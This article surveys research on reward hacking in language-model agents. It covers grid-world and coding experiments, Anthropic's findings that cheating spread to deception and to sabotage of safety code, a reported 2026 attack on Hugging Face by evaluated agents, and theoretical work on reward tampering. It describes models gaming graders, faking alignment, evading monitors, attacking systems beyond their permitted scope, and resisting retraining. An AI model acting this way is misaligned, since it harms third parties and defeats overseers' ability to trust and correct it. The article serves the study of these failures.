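*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) studies how this behaviour develops in small grid worlds that keep two scores. The agent sees a map made of text characters and moves one square at a time. Training raises the observed reward, while the hidden reward measures what the designers wanted. In a task called Boat Race, the agent earns observed reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction, but the designers want it to complete laps. In Absent Supervisor, a shortcut crosses a hazardous square, and the observed reward penalises taking it only when a supervisor is present.

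Çağatan and Zhao first tried four language models without further training. In Absent Supervisor, all four took the shortcut whether or not a supervisor was present. GPT-5-mini averaged 28.1 in observed reward and 13.4 in hidden reward. Çağatan and Zhao call this specification gaming, but the prompts described neither the goal nor the rewards, so a model might have taken the shortcut because it didn't know the rule. Misunderstanding could also produce a good score. On a task that tests whether agents avoid an off-switch, one Qwen model did well because it mistook the switch for an object to collect.

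The training experiments are more informative. Çağatan and Zhao used GRPO to train four Qwen models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Before training, all four scored near the minimum and had no comparable gap between the two rewards. The table gives approximate results after training for the two largest models.

| Task and model | Observed reward | Hidden reward |
|---|---|---|
| Absent Supervisor, 7 billion parameters (two of three runs) | 25 | 10 |
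| Absent Supervisor, 14 billion parameters | 40 | 25 |
| Boat Race, 7 and 14 billion parameters | 22 | 0 |

In Boat Race, the trained agents stepped back and forth on a single arrow tile and never completed a lap. The 14-billion-parameter runs ended before they had fully converged, so their figures are provisional.

When Çağatan and Zhao improved credit assignment by replacing GRPO with GiGPO, which also compares individual actions taken from the same position, the agents in Absent Supervisor still learned the same exploit. Prompts that encouraged exploration only delayed it. Extending the agents' memory from 2 steps to 10 made no difference, nor did a small bonus for randomness in their choice of words. A bonus ten times larger made the outputs incoherent.

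None of these changes can reinforce a good strategy that the policy never tries. If one attempt in 1,000 completed a lap, for example, about 0.4% of four-attempt groups would include a completed lap. In the remaining groups, GRPO would compare only attempts without a lap, and the back-and-forth loop scores well among those.

Çağatan and Zhao attribute the failures to poor exploration. That explanation fits Boat Race better than Absent Supervisor. The loop in Boat Race earned an observed reward of about 22, less than half the estimated maximum of 50, so an agent that discovered laps could have raised both its observed and hidden rewards. In Absent Supervisor, the largest model reached roughly the maximum observed reward, but its hidden reward was 15 points lower. More exploration would not close that gap, because the shortcut earns more observed reward when the supervisor is absent.

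A correct reward did not guarantee good behaviour either. On an island map where the observed and hidden rewards were identical, the smaller models mistook water for the goal. Entering the water ended the attempt, and the agent lost a point for each extra step, so drowning quickly scored better than wandering, and training reinforced the mistake. One run of the largest model learned to reach the real goal, but other runs did not do so reliably.

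Coding agents don't always learn to exploit their tests. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes reinforcement learning on coding problems, mainly with Qwen models of 8 and 14 billion parameters. The first attempts to elicit exploits failed.

### From cheating on tests to other misconduct

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic made exploits easier for a model to find by teaching it about them in advance. They took a pretrained language model and trained it further on documents that described ways to cheat on programming tasks, such as ending the test program early so that the work appears to succeed. According to MPost's *Anthropic Study Reveals Claude AI Developing Deceptive Behaviors Without Explicit Training* (2025), they then used reinforcement learning on real programming tasks from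 earlier training runs for Anthropic's Claude models. They focused on tasks with at least one known weakness.

The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At the same point in training, it also became more likely to deceive users, cooperate with imaginary cyberattackers, evade monitoring and reason about harmful goals, although nobody had trained it to do these things. In one test, the model worked on the code for the research project itself, and in 12% of trials it sabotaged that code in ways that could make misconduct harder to detect.

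The researchers also asked the model simple questions such as "What are your goals?" In half of its responses, its private reasoning suggested that it was only pretending to share its developers' aims. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* gives an example in which the model reasoned that it should conceal its goal of hacking Anthropic's servers, then wrote what it called a plausible lie about wanting to help people.

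Anthropic designed the evaluations to provoke extreme behaviour and deliberately concentrated on vulnerable training tasks, so these percentages are not estimates of how often released models misbehave. The more important result is that misconduct rose just as cheating began, though the timing alone can't prove that one caused the other.

*Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* provides separate evidence from models trained on examples of exploits rather than with reinforcement learning. After fine-tuning on tasks where exploits did minor harm, the rate of successful exploits on tasks where they did serious harm rose from 28% to 78%. Fine-tuning only on tasks without oversight raised the rate of exploits that required evading oversight from 23% to 50%. All the tasks were synthetic and similar in structure, so generalising between them was easier than it would be between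 real jobs.

### Permission to exploit

Anthropic first tried to correct its model with ordinary RLHF. The Decoder reports that the model then appeared aligned in chat but remained misaligned in programming. A developer who tested only conversations could have concluded that the problem was gone.

Changing the instructions during reinforcement learning worked better. In this method, called inoculation prompting, developers tell the model that exploiting the grader is acceptable. This greatly reduced the other misconduct, while strict warnings against exploits increased it. The usual explanation is that cheating teaches a model something broader about breaking rules only when it goes against instructions.

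Suppose a model has a 1% chance of acting as a malicious character and a 99% chance of acting as a helpful one. Suppose also that when the instructions forbid exploits, the malicious character uses them 90% of the time and the helpful one 1% of the time. Any exploit then has a 48% chance of having come from the malicious character, so reinforcing the exploit could also reinforce that character. If the instructions allow exploits and both characters use them 90% of the time, that chance stays at 1%.

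*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) uses five prompts that vary in how much permission developers give the model to exploit its grader. The most permissive asks the model to exploit whenever it can and explains that this will help the developers understand their training environments. Another says only that the solution must pass the grading script. A neutral prompt describes the known exploits without judging them. A fourth forbids them, and the strictest also says that only dangerously misaligned AIs would use them.

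These prompts are used during training, whereas METR asked models not to cheat after they had been trained. With inoculation, the grader still rewards the exploit, so training can still teach the model to cheat instead of doing the intended work. But less of the misconduct spreads to other situations, and the developer can see which tasks have weaknesses.

Using documents to tell a model about exploits gives less protection. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) used about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model then trained on 103 coding problems whose tests the researchers had made incorrect, so that exploits would earn reward. Control models trained on a version without the vulnerabilities. The documents did not prevent the wider misalignment that followed from cheating, although each condition had only four or five runs.

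In preliminary experiments at Anthropic, Hu, Wright and colleagues found that training on documents about Claude's tendency to exploit rewards could raise or lower that behaviour, even though the documents contained no demonstrations of it (*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*). Such documents may change how a model predicts it will behave without changing what it learns from cheating.

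Rogero notes that researchers still don't fully understand why inoculation works, and that their current understanding is poor. He also cites evidence that common treatments can leave misconduct hidden until a particular context triggers it. Anthropic already uses inoculation but recommends combining it with other safeguards.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked outside systems while taking a cybersecurity evaluation. Their main target was Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, datasets and benchmarks. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) attributes the attack to a large group of OpenAI's agents. Rogero writes that the agents also attacked several other victims, apparently to cheat on their tests.

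METR's investigators, Greenblatt, Cotra and Wijk, published a separate report that August. They found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack, which seemed to be aimed mainly at learning how the evaluation's scorer worked and less at stealing the answer keys.

That finding is uncertain. Investigators have to infer motives from what the agents wrote and did, and hundreds of agents may not have shared one motive. A model's written reasoning can also omit what influenced its actions. But learning how the scorer works and stealing the answers are both ways to get a higher score, so the broad conclusion that the agents were trying to raise their score doesn't depend on which motive mattered more.

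This was an evaluation, so no reward model was training the agents as they attacked, but earlier training may have contributed. Rogero, citing a conference talk by Eric Wallace and Michael Dalton, reports that OpenAI's models had exploited an internal software system for more than two months, and that they first used it to exchange messages and later had administrator control. OpenAI discovered this after a crash in early July. It revoked the access and fixed the weaknesses but continued training, and within days the agents had found a new way to communicate through the same system.

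Rogero argues that training during those months reinforced cooperative exploit-seeking. This is plausible, since successful exploits can raise scores, but the sequence of events can't show how much of the later behaviour came from that training. Measuring that would require a controlled comparison with a model prepared in the same way but without that episode.

### Training on eighty vulnerable environments

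Anthropic published an experiment in August 2026 that comes closer to such a comparison. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of Claude Opus, one of the company's large models, on 80 of its real training environments. According to ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化*, the company had either observed reward hacking in these environments or judged it possible. The experiment imitates a training run in which developers made little effort to find and remove exploits.

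The resulting model, Hacker-Opus, learned to exploit the environments and then did much worse things in simulated evaluations. In one simulation, it was told that it had access to the real internet but that no outside system was a permitted target. It attacked a third party's system even after describing that system as real. In a simulation based on the July incident, it stole credentials, tried to get the answers from Hugging Face and tried to take control of the grader.

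A third simulation included notes from an earlier agent that had considered an attack on Hugging Face and stopped for ethical reasons. Hacker-Opus read the notes, checked that the target appeared real and attacked it anyway. In other tests, Hacker-Opus tampered with its own reward function, gave advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader, and repeatedly tried to evade safety monitoring to cheat on a task.

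Qi and colleagues used the same model before the exploit training as a control, and it never made an unauthorised attack in these tests. ITmedia reports that Anthropic's released models didn't show comparably dangerous behaviour either. Qi and colleagues' comparison shows that something in the additional training caused the change, but it doesn't completely separate the effect of the exploits from other effects of more reinforcement learning. The ideal control for that would be the same amount of training on repaired versions of the same 80 environments.

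Hacker-Opus appeared aligned when a test had no clear grader and no way to earn a high score through misconduct. Qi and colleagues found no evidence of self-preservation, sabotage of research or attempts to obtain reward after the current task. They tentatively conclude that reward hacking in training is a plausible risk factor for the recent cybersecurity incidents.

Hacker-Opus showed no research sabotage, unlike the model in Anthropic's 2025 experiment, which sabotaged safety code in 12% of trials. The two experiments used different starting models and training environments, and the earlier one taught the exploits through documents, so either the model or the training could explain the difference. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* also contrasts Hacker-Opus with a 2025 experiment by Owain Evans and colleagues, in which training on insecure code made a model behave badly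 in ordinary conversation. Hacker-Opus refused harmful requests from ordinary users, but complied when the researchers added a visible grader and told the model it would be graded.

This dependence on a grader has led researchers to ask whether such a model has reward as a goal. OpenAI calls a model reward-seeking if it represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. A tester who gives such a model a harmful request without a grader may therefore see nothing unusual.

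Faulty environments are common enough to make the experiment relevant to ordinary training. ITmedia reports that Anthropic froze changes to its production environments for about a month in April 2026 while it reviewed them. More than 10% had a problem such as reward hacking, a broken task or a wrong setting. In February, the company had discarded three days of training for Claude Mythos Preview after finding signs of reward hacking.

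### What current rates measure

Published rates of exploiting graders range from below 1% to 95%, largely because researchers use different tasks and prompts and count different behaviour as exploits. Exploits are easiest to count on impossible problems, where the tests contradict the instructions. An honest solution fails those tests, so a pass indicates an exploit. *Reward Hacking*, an unofficial digest of Anthropic's model card, reports that Claude Mythos Preview cheated on Anthropic's impossible coding problems in 37.5% of cases, or 20.0% when the prompt discouraged it, and that these rates were lower than for any previous model tested.

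On solvable tasks, researchers have to distinguish exploits from honest successes. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared three methods: extra tests hidden from the agent, a language model as judge, and a check for edits to the test files. The judge was highly effective in clear cases, while the extra tests added little.

Rogero collects several other figures from 2026. METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to exploit an early version of the MirrorCode evaluation in about 80% of attempts. Cursor used a model to review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 on a software benchmark, and judged that 63% of the successful ones had retrieved a known solution. The research group Transluce judged that nearly 2% of real coding sessions contained severe misconduct, such as seriously misreporting success or weakening the review process. The 63% and 2% figures can't be compared directly because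 they have different denominators.

The same sources disagree on whether more capable models cheat more. Cursor found that they generally do, except for OpenAI's GPT models. In tests on impossible coding problems, they also generally cheated more, except for Claude. On a benchmark of long coding projects, more capable models cheated less.

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published a comparison of current models on its Frontier Hazard Tracker. ITHome's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* notes that most public safety data had come from developers' own tests. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that Gray Swan funds its own public assessments and controls their conclusions.

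| Model | Rate of reward hacking across 25 scenarios |
|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| SpaceXAI Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the first seven places. A gap as large as 0.8% to 62.8% is good evidence that the models behave differently in these scenarios, and it suggests that developers can reduce known kinds of exploit. It doesn't show what causes the difference, because the models differ in their training data, environments and safeguards as well as in their abilities.

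A rate of 0.8% across 25 scenarios equals a fifth of one scenario, so the score must average repeated runs or partial results. Repeating the same 25 scenarios gives a more precise estimate of the rate within them, but much less information about other scenarios. If a model never cheated in 25 scenarios drawn at random from its future work, a 95% confidence level would still allow a cheating rate of up to 11% in that work. Test scenarios are not a random sample, so the real uncertainty is larger.

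Benchmark designers also can't include weaknesses they haven't thought of. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) found eight recurring kinds of flaw in past incidents and built a system that uses coding agents to look for more. This can widen a test's coverage, but an agent being evaluated may still find a flaw that the search missed.

Small changes in a prompt's wording can also change how often models exploit their graders. *Quickly assessing reward hacking like behavior in LLMs* tested leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic in four scenarios and found the results highly sensitive to the prompt. Testing a model with one prompt per scenario would therefore not be enough to show how it responds to different users.

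Models may also behave better when they suspect a test. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure genuine AI alignment* describes an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research on covert actions, such as lying or secretly breaking rules. Training reduced the rate of covert actions from 13.0% to 0.4% for the o3 model. But the rate rose when the researchers removed thoughts about being tested from the model's written reasoning, and fell when they added such thoughts. Part of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use.

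OpenAI now measures how often GPT-6 Astra reasons about its grading, reward or monitoring. The measure counts only reasoning that the model writes down, so even if the count is low, these considerations could still influence the model without being mentioned.

A low exploit rate is more reassuring for a single low-stakes task than for a large deployment. If the 0.8% rate applied to a million tasks, there would be 8,000 exploits. Most might only waste a user's time, but an average rate counts a false test result the same as an attack on an outside company.

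*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) examines four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during evaluations. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic could not identify a single root cause, so these cases are weaker evidence about reward hacking than the experiment with Hacker-Opus.

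Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set that contained the fourth incident. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that were flagged, and found nothing else as severe. The company acknowledges that it had no warning of misalignment this serious from its pre-release audits. It has since added tests for the same behaviour, including a misconfigured security task that cannot be solved within the permitted scope.

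## Whether a planning agent can be trusted to maximise a learned reward

Most of the policies described so far came across an error in their reward during training and then repeated the behaviour that exploited it. A planning agent can exploit such an error with behaviour it has never tried, because it predicts where different sequences of actions would lead and picks the one with the best predicted result. If a reward model scores those results, the agent will search for whatever the reward model scores highest, even if that score is wrong.

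The case against building such an agent starts from generous assumptions. People's judgements are perfect, and developers keep updating the reward model with new ones. The agent really does try to maximise the reward model's score, and has no other goal. Any harm must then come from the reward model's errors. The argument has five premises:

1. The reward model gives wrong scores to some states unlike those in its training data.
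2. A planner can find such states without having visited them.
3. The reward model scores some of them above every state that people intended.
4. Those states are bad for people.
5. People correct the reward model too late to prevent the harm.

### Testing the premises

Reward models make errors on unfamiliar inputs, and searching for a high score can produce strange results. When researchers searched for the image that one image classifier scored highest as a Dalmatian, the result was not a picture of a dog, though it was closer to one than random noise would be. Larger reward models were more robust to optimisation in experiments by Gao and colleagues, so future ones may be much more robust than today's. But a planner can search any state it can reach, so the reward model would have to be reliable far from its training data as well as near it. That might require a reward model capable of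 sophisticated reasoning about goals, which could itself be dangerous.

To find an error in the reward model without first exploiting it, an agent needs to predict both the consequences of its actions and the score they would receive. Predicting the score is easy if developers let the agent query the reward model while planning. An agent that obtained the reward model's parameters could even calculate a high-scoring state and then look for actions that lead to it. An agent that has seen only the scores for its own past behaviour has to extrapolate, and may fail to predict an erroneous score for a state it has not visited.

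How easily a planner finds a plan that the reward model overrates also depends on whether partial progress towards that plan raises the predicted score. Suppose a plan consists of thirty yes-or-no choices, which gives about a billion possible plans, and the reward model badly overrates one of them. If each choice that matches that plan raises the score regardless of the others, the planner can find it with thirty comparisons. If the score jumps only when all thirty choices match, planning is hardly better than random sampling, unless the agent understands why the reward model would err there.

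The premise that a reward model will mistakenly score some state above every intended one rests on the number of unfamiliar states. If each had an independent one-in-a-million chance of outscoring the best intended state, at least one of 10 million such states would almost certainly do so. But real errors aren't independent, and a network that fits people's judgements is far from a random function that happens to fit the same data. The highest-scoring state might be close to what people wanted, in which case the agent would lose some value without causing a disaster.

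It is less clear that the overrated states would be bad for people. People depend on fairly specific conditions, so most very unusual states of the world would probably be harmful. But an overrated state could also be harmless, such as a file of meaningless text. Serious harm is more likely if the agent can keep raising its score by using up things people need, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, or if it has to stop people from interfering.

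The usual answer to these problems is online learning, which means retraining the reward model on fresh human judgements as the policy changes. The reward model then only has to be right about what the current policy does, and each round of judgements allows a little more optimisation. On this view, the remedy for a fragile reward model is to collect more human labels, and larger models have tended to need fewer of them.

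One reply is that this trend may not continue. RLHF has mostly brought out abilities that a language model already had. It may take far more training to teach a model to do something better than any person can, and people may not be able to supply judgements fast enough. If correcting one error does little to prevent the next, the number of labels needed could also grow much faster than the difficulty of the task.

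The other reply is that online learning corrects an error after the agent has exploited it, and a planner's first attempt may already do the damage. If the agent deletes a company's backups, retraining the reward model won't restore them. The agent may also foresee the retraining and have a reason to prevent it. Suppose the current reward model gives an overrated state a score of 10, and gives a score of 6 to the state the agent would bring about after retraining. The agent would then gain 4 points, by the current scores, if it prevented the retraining.

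Developers could return the policy to an earlier checkpoint after every correction, to remove anything it learned from a wrong score. This would not reverse the policy's effects on the world outside it. The argument is therefore strongest for an agent that can carry out an untried plan with large and lasting effects, and much weaker for a policy that learns by trial and error in a sandbox or an agent whose plans someone checks first.

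### Errors that appear before they do harm

Many known reward-model errors are more embarrassing than dangerous. A policy that exploits one might fill stories with the word "galactic" or hover a robot gripper in front of a camera. Even weak models find errors like these, so developers notice them early, and they have a commercial reason to fix them because they make the system less useful. If all reward-model errors were like this, they would waste labels and make the product worse, but the serious dangers would come from policies that can fool raters or that have learned goals of their own.

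Cursor's experience fits this view. Its coding agent learned to avoid bad scores by making broken tool calls, and the company noticed and changed the reward. But the objection covers only errors that developers notice before any harm is done. If a reward model has 100 exploitable errors and developers find and fix 95 through testing, a more capable planner may be the first to find the 5 that the tests missed.

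A system can exploit its reward and still look useful. The robots that learned to open the wrong drawer also got better at opening the right one. Correcting the reward may also not undo everything the agent learned from a wrong score. When Williams and colleagues filtered out false booking confirmations, their assistant began to talk users out of booking. The benign-failure objection therefore depends on small failures coming before large ones of the same kind, and on the fixes for the small ones also working for the large ones. This is plausible if an agent's abilities and permissions grow slowly, but less so if a new agent is much better at planning and is given much wider access at the same time.

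### How much information a safe reward needs

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, formalise this worry as a theorem about information. In their model, a designer's true reward r* assigns a value between −1 and 1 to every possible outcome, where an outcome is a whole history of future observations. The agent doesn't know r* and maximises a proxy reward r̂ instead. Both rewards are consequentialist objectives because they depend only on the outcome, not on the actions that led to it.

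An environment ρ* determines how likely each policy is to produce each outcome. The agent knows ρ* and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward r̂. The designer has to fix r̂ without knowing ρ*, which means formally that r̂ is independent of ρ* given the true reward r*.

The mutual information I(r*; r̂) measures, in bits, how much the proxy reveals about the true reward. A designer who conveys a fixed-length message of k bits can't produce a proxy with more than k bits of mutual information. In RLHF, each comparison supplies at most one bit if the pairs are chosen without regard to r*, so the 300,000 comparisons in the largest experiment by Aouad and colleagues would supply at most 300,000 bits.

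Marklund and colleagues measure performance against two baselines:

- **The contemporary value, V₀**, is the best average true reward from a policy chosen with no information about the environment or the designer's wishes. A humanoid robot with an untrained network falls over and lies there, which is useless but does little harm.
- **The primordial value, V̄**, is the best average true reward from a capable agent that maximises a reward function containing no such information. A superintelligent robot with a random reward function might rearrange the world to suit it.

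They assume that V̄ is not negative. In the cases they have in mind, V̄ and s, the standard deviation of the true reward that such an agent obtains, are both close to zero, while V₀ is well above zero. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold T, which lies between V̄ + s/2 and V₀ and is therefore no higher than what an uninformed policy would achieve. A catastrophe in this sense need not mean human extinction, and how bad it is in practice depends on where the designer sets T.

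The main theorem gives the least information a proxy must contain if the agent's average true reward is to reach T:

I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) × D(T ‖ V̄ + s/2)

D is the KL divergence between two weighted coins, one that lands heads with probability T and the other with probability V̄ + s/2. The p in the formula is the attainability of the easiest outcome to bring about. An outcome's attainability is the highest probability with which any policy could produce it in a given environment, averaged over the possible environments.

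The theorem also requires that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution, and that these rewards are independent of the set of outcome distributions the agent could bring about. The rewards can still depend on which policy leads to which outcome, which is how an uninformed policy can do well even though most outcomes are bad.

The proof uses the fact that no outcome can occur with average probability above p. The agent's results are therefore spread over at least 1/p outcomes, and the proxy has to rank good ones at the top of a list about that long. Since the reward of one outcome gives no information about the reward of another, the designer has to supply information about each separately.

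In a simple example, each outcome is either safe, with a value of 1, or unsafe, with a value of 0, and T is 0.5. Only one outcome in 1,000 is safe, but 90% of policies lead to a safe one. An uninformed policy is then worth 0.9, while optimising an arbitrary reward is worth only 0.001.

Now sort the outcomes at random into a billion groups, of which only one will turn out to be attainable. The designer doesn't know which, so the proxy's favourite outcome has to be safe in at least half of all the groups. In this case the proof doesn't need the s/2 term, and each group requires

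0.5 log₂(0.5/0.001) + 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.999) ≈ 4 bits

A billion groups need 4 billion bits, or at least 4 billion comparisons. With 1,000 groups, the minimum would be about 4,000 bits, which a modest preference dataset might supply. The conclusion therefore depends almost entirely on how small p is.

Marklund and colleagues argue that p is tiny in practice, because a detailed future history is very unlikely to be attainable exactly as specified. They suggest that describing one outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and that a designer might have to list millions or billions of such outcomes. These figures illustrate the scale and are not measurements.

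### Whether generalisation rescues the designer

Independence between outcomes is a very strong assumption because it rules out learning from examples, yet a person who dislikes one blackout probably dislikes the next one too. A second theorem groups outcomes into known categories, each with a single true reward independent of the others. The formula stays the same, except that p is now the attainability of the category that is easiest to reach.

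A category is at least as attainable as any single outcome in it, so the requirement cannot rise. Marklund and colleagues argue that it may not fall either. They consider a deterministic environment in which either all the outcomes in a category are attainable or none are, so the category is exactly as hard to reach as any single outcome in it.

The result depends heavily on that assumption. Suppose one category is "the electricity grid runs much as it did last year". A capable agent could presumably bring about some version of it in nearly every environment, even though it couldn't bring about every detailed version. The value of p would then be close to 1, the lower bound would shrink to a few bits, and the theorem would no longer rule out a safe proxy. This doesn't show that a safe proxy exists, because the theorem only gives a minimum.

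Reward models built on language models draw on a large amount of text about what people value, so the human comparisons are only part of their information about r*. One could count the text as part of the designer's message, which would make the message enormous, or as background knowledge, in which case the rewards of different outcomes would no longer look independent. The small number of comparisons in a preference dataset is therefore not enough to show that the reward model can't generalise correctly, though neither way of counting the text proves that it does.

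### A coding agent that runs a power grid

Marklund and colleagues apply their definitions to a coding agent that maintains the software for a utility company's electricity grid. The contemporary value is the value of having people run the grid as they do now, without the agent. If the agent does nothing, the company keeps that value. If it acts at random, it might cause a few minor problems, but it would need skill even to write a code change that the company accepts.

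Suppose the agent's reward depends on the number of outages and on whether its code passes regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. A capable agent can reduce the count by loosening the limits. The tests might catch this, so the agent modifies the simulator as well. Both measures improve, while the risk of a catastrophic blackout rises.

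The company could forbid changes to the limits and lock the simulator. Marklund and colleagues accept that designers can usually patch a failure once they have identified it, but they claim that there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

The example uses hand-written measures, and a learned reward model might do better. If it read the agent's code changes and had learned to penalise loosened safety limits, it could give the plan a low score. The agent would then look for a dangerous change that the reward model doesn't penalise. The example doesn't show whether one exists, because that depends on how the reward model generalises.

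### Why a weaker agent can be safer and more useful

In this model an agent causes a catastrophe because it is competent, so limiting the agent can help. A third theorem, which Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' Law, covers an agent that starts from a uniform distribution over the best uninformed policies and is under limited pressure to improve on them. The agent follows the exact solution to the KL-penalised objective, with that distribution as the reference and the optimisation pressure in place of 1/λ.

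The theorem requires finite numbers of policies and outcomes, and some chance that the starting policies differ in true value. Under these conditions, for any positive number of bits, however small, some proxy containing no more than that much information beats the contemporary value when optimised with some positive amount of pressure.

The proof uses a proxy equal to ηr* plus independent noise, where r* is the true reward and η is a small positive number. At the start, each unit of pressure raises the average true reward by η times the variance in true value among the starting policies. For example, if there are two policies worth 0.4 and 0.6, and nobody knows which is which, the variance is 0.01. With η = 0.1, the average true reward then initially rises by 0.001 per unit of pressure.

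Optimising lightly against a learned reward gives a small but real improvement. Noise in the reward is as likely to raise the score of the worse policy as the better one, so it cancels out on average and leaves the small true signal. An agent that optimises hard picks whichever policy's score the noise happened to raise most, which can be disastrous when there are vastly many options and most are bad.

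This gives a rise and fall like the one Gao and colleagues measured, but the theorems cover only the two ends and don't locate the peak. The third theorem shows that a suitable proxy exists, but it doesn't show that any given reward model is one. Marklund and colleagues list early stopping and a penalty for departing from a base policy as practical ways to limit an agent, and acknowledge that both also limit what it can achieve.

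### A fixed objective, scored on outcomes, with perfect planning

The information requirement is so large mainly because the designer has to fix the proxy in advance. In the simple case, a designer who could wait until the agent had worked out which group was attainable would need information about one group instead of a billion, and the minimum would fall from 4 billion bits to about 4. Marklund and colleagues recognise this, and suggest that the designer could give feedback as the agent acts, and that the agent could ask about uncertain outcomes and learn from its surroundings what the designer wants.

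Developers already do something close to updating the proxy when they collect fresh comparisons, so the theorem doesn't directly cover RLHF with regular human feedback. It may still describe what happens between updates. But continued updating helps only if the agent asks before it acts and doesn't prevent the correction.

Another strong assumption is that the objective scores only outcomes. Marklund and colleagues contrast such consequentialist objectives with deontological ones, which evaluate actions directly, as in training an agent to imitate people. Their claim that their results apply to any objective that modern industrial AI development produces seems too broad. A chat reward model usually scores the response itself, not what happens after someone reads it. A reward model for agents can take every command as input, so developers can penalise an agent for disabling an alarm even if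 nothing goes wrong afterwards.

Judging an agent's actions rather than their outcomes requires a judge who can recognise a good action. Consequentialist objectives are appealing partly because they avoid this requirement: a designer could reward an agent for curing cancer without knowing how to do it. If people can't follow the agent's steps, they may have to choose between restricting it to methods they understand and scoring results whose causes they can't check. An agent that searches for high scores also has a reason to look for actions that the reward model rates as acceptable and that still lead to the same overrated outcome.

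The agent in the theorem also knows its environment perfectly and always finds the best policy, while real agents have incomplete knowledge and limited time to search. In practice, developers often stop training early and release a system with frozen parameters, which doesn't explicitly optimise any reward while people use it. Such a system might still behave as if it were optimising one, and Marklund and colleagues call for research on when such systems are safe.

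### Whether trained agents pursue reward

The planning argument and the theorem both assume an agent that maximises the proxy. Developers can build one directly by having a program generate plans and pick the one the reward model scores highest, as best-of-n does for single responses. It is less obvious that reinforcement learning produces such an agent. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that it usually won't.

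Turner's example is a robot whose trainer presses a button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The button triggers an update that strengthens whatever led to the action, such as a tendency to grab rubbish when it comes into view. Later, the robot learns enough to realise that it could press the button itself. Turner sees no reason why it would, because training has strengthened its tendency to tidy up, not a desire for updates. Pressing the button would also make it care more about the button and less about rubbish, so a robot that wants a clean room would avoid pressing it.

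Training selects for policies with high reward, but Turner points out that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies the reward. If the rewarded goal is the only red object in the training environment, training favours reaching red objects exactly as much as earning reward. Similarly, evolution selected for genetic fitness but produced people who mostly want other things.

Policies sometimes learn a goal that merely coincided with the reward during training, a failure known as goal misgeneralisation. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right through the level instead. An agent like this isn't trying to exploit a reward model's errors, so the planning argument doesn't apply to it. It isn't necessarily safer, because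 if it became a capable planner, it would plan towards the wrong goal.

Turner acknowledges that his argument concerns policy-gradient methods, which make rewarded actions more likely without planning against a model of the reward, and that he had not yet analysed training that starts from a language model. He also allows that training on a wide variety of tasks might strengthen reasoning about reward, since the tasks have reward in common. This would happen most directly in an agent that already thinks about reward. If it earns reward after such thoughts, the update will strengthen them.

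The forum post *when is reward ever the optimization target* reports a disagreement with the writer Gwern, who argued that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. The distinction between methods may also be unclear, because a policy-gradient method can produce a network that plans internally, and that planning might aim at reward or at something else. Developers therefore can't tell what a trained agent pursues just from knowing which algorithm trained it.

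### Why an agent might tamper with its reward

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argued in 2022 that a sufficiently advanced agent which plans to obtain reward would probably interfere with how it receives that reward. Suppose a box displays a number that shows how well things are going, and a camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as reward. The agent's experience is equally consistent with reward depending on the number on the box and with reward depending on the number the camera sees. The agent could easily test which is true by holding a card with a higher number in front of the camera, and it would find that reward depends on what the camera sees. It could then get the maximum reward whatever happened in the world, and would have a reason to stop anyone from removing the card.

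The card would work even if the number on the box were always right, but only an agent that chooses actions for the reward it expects to receive would try the card. Turner's robot wouldn't run the test, because the card wouldn't help it deal with the rubbish.

A planner's behaviour also depends on how it evaluates the future. If it judges plans by the number it predicts the scoring program will record, it will rate overwriting the record highly. If it instead uses its current reward model to judge the predicted state of the world, overwriting the record gains it nothing unless the reward model happens to score that state highly. This second design removes one reason to tamper, but the agent still has a reason to prevent its reward model from being replaced, because a replacement would lead it to do things that the current model scores lower.

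### Evidence of reward-seeking in language models

Language models can learn to act on beliefs about what a reward model favours. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model on documents that described supposed biases in reward models, then trained it to exploit some of them. It also exploited other biases it had only read about. The researchers set out to create this behaviour, so their experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training produces it.

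Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, looked for reward-seeking in a model that nobody had deliberately trained to seek reward. They changed the model's beliefs about what the grader rewards and measured how far its behaviour changed to match.

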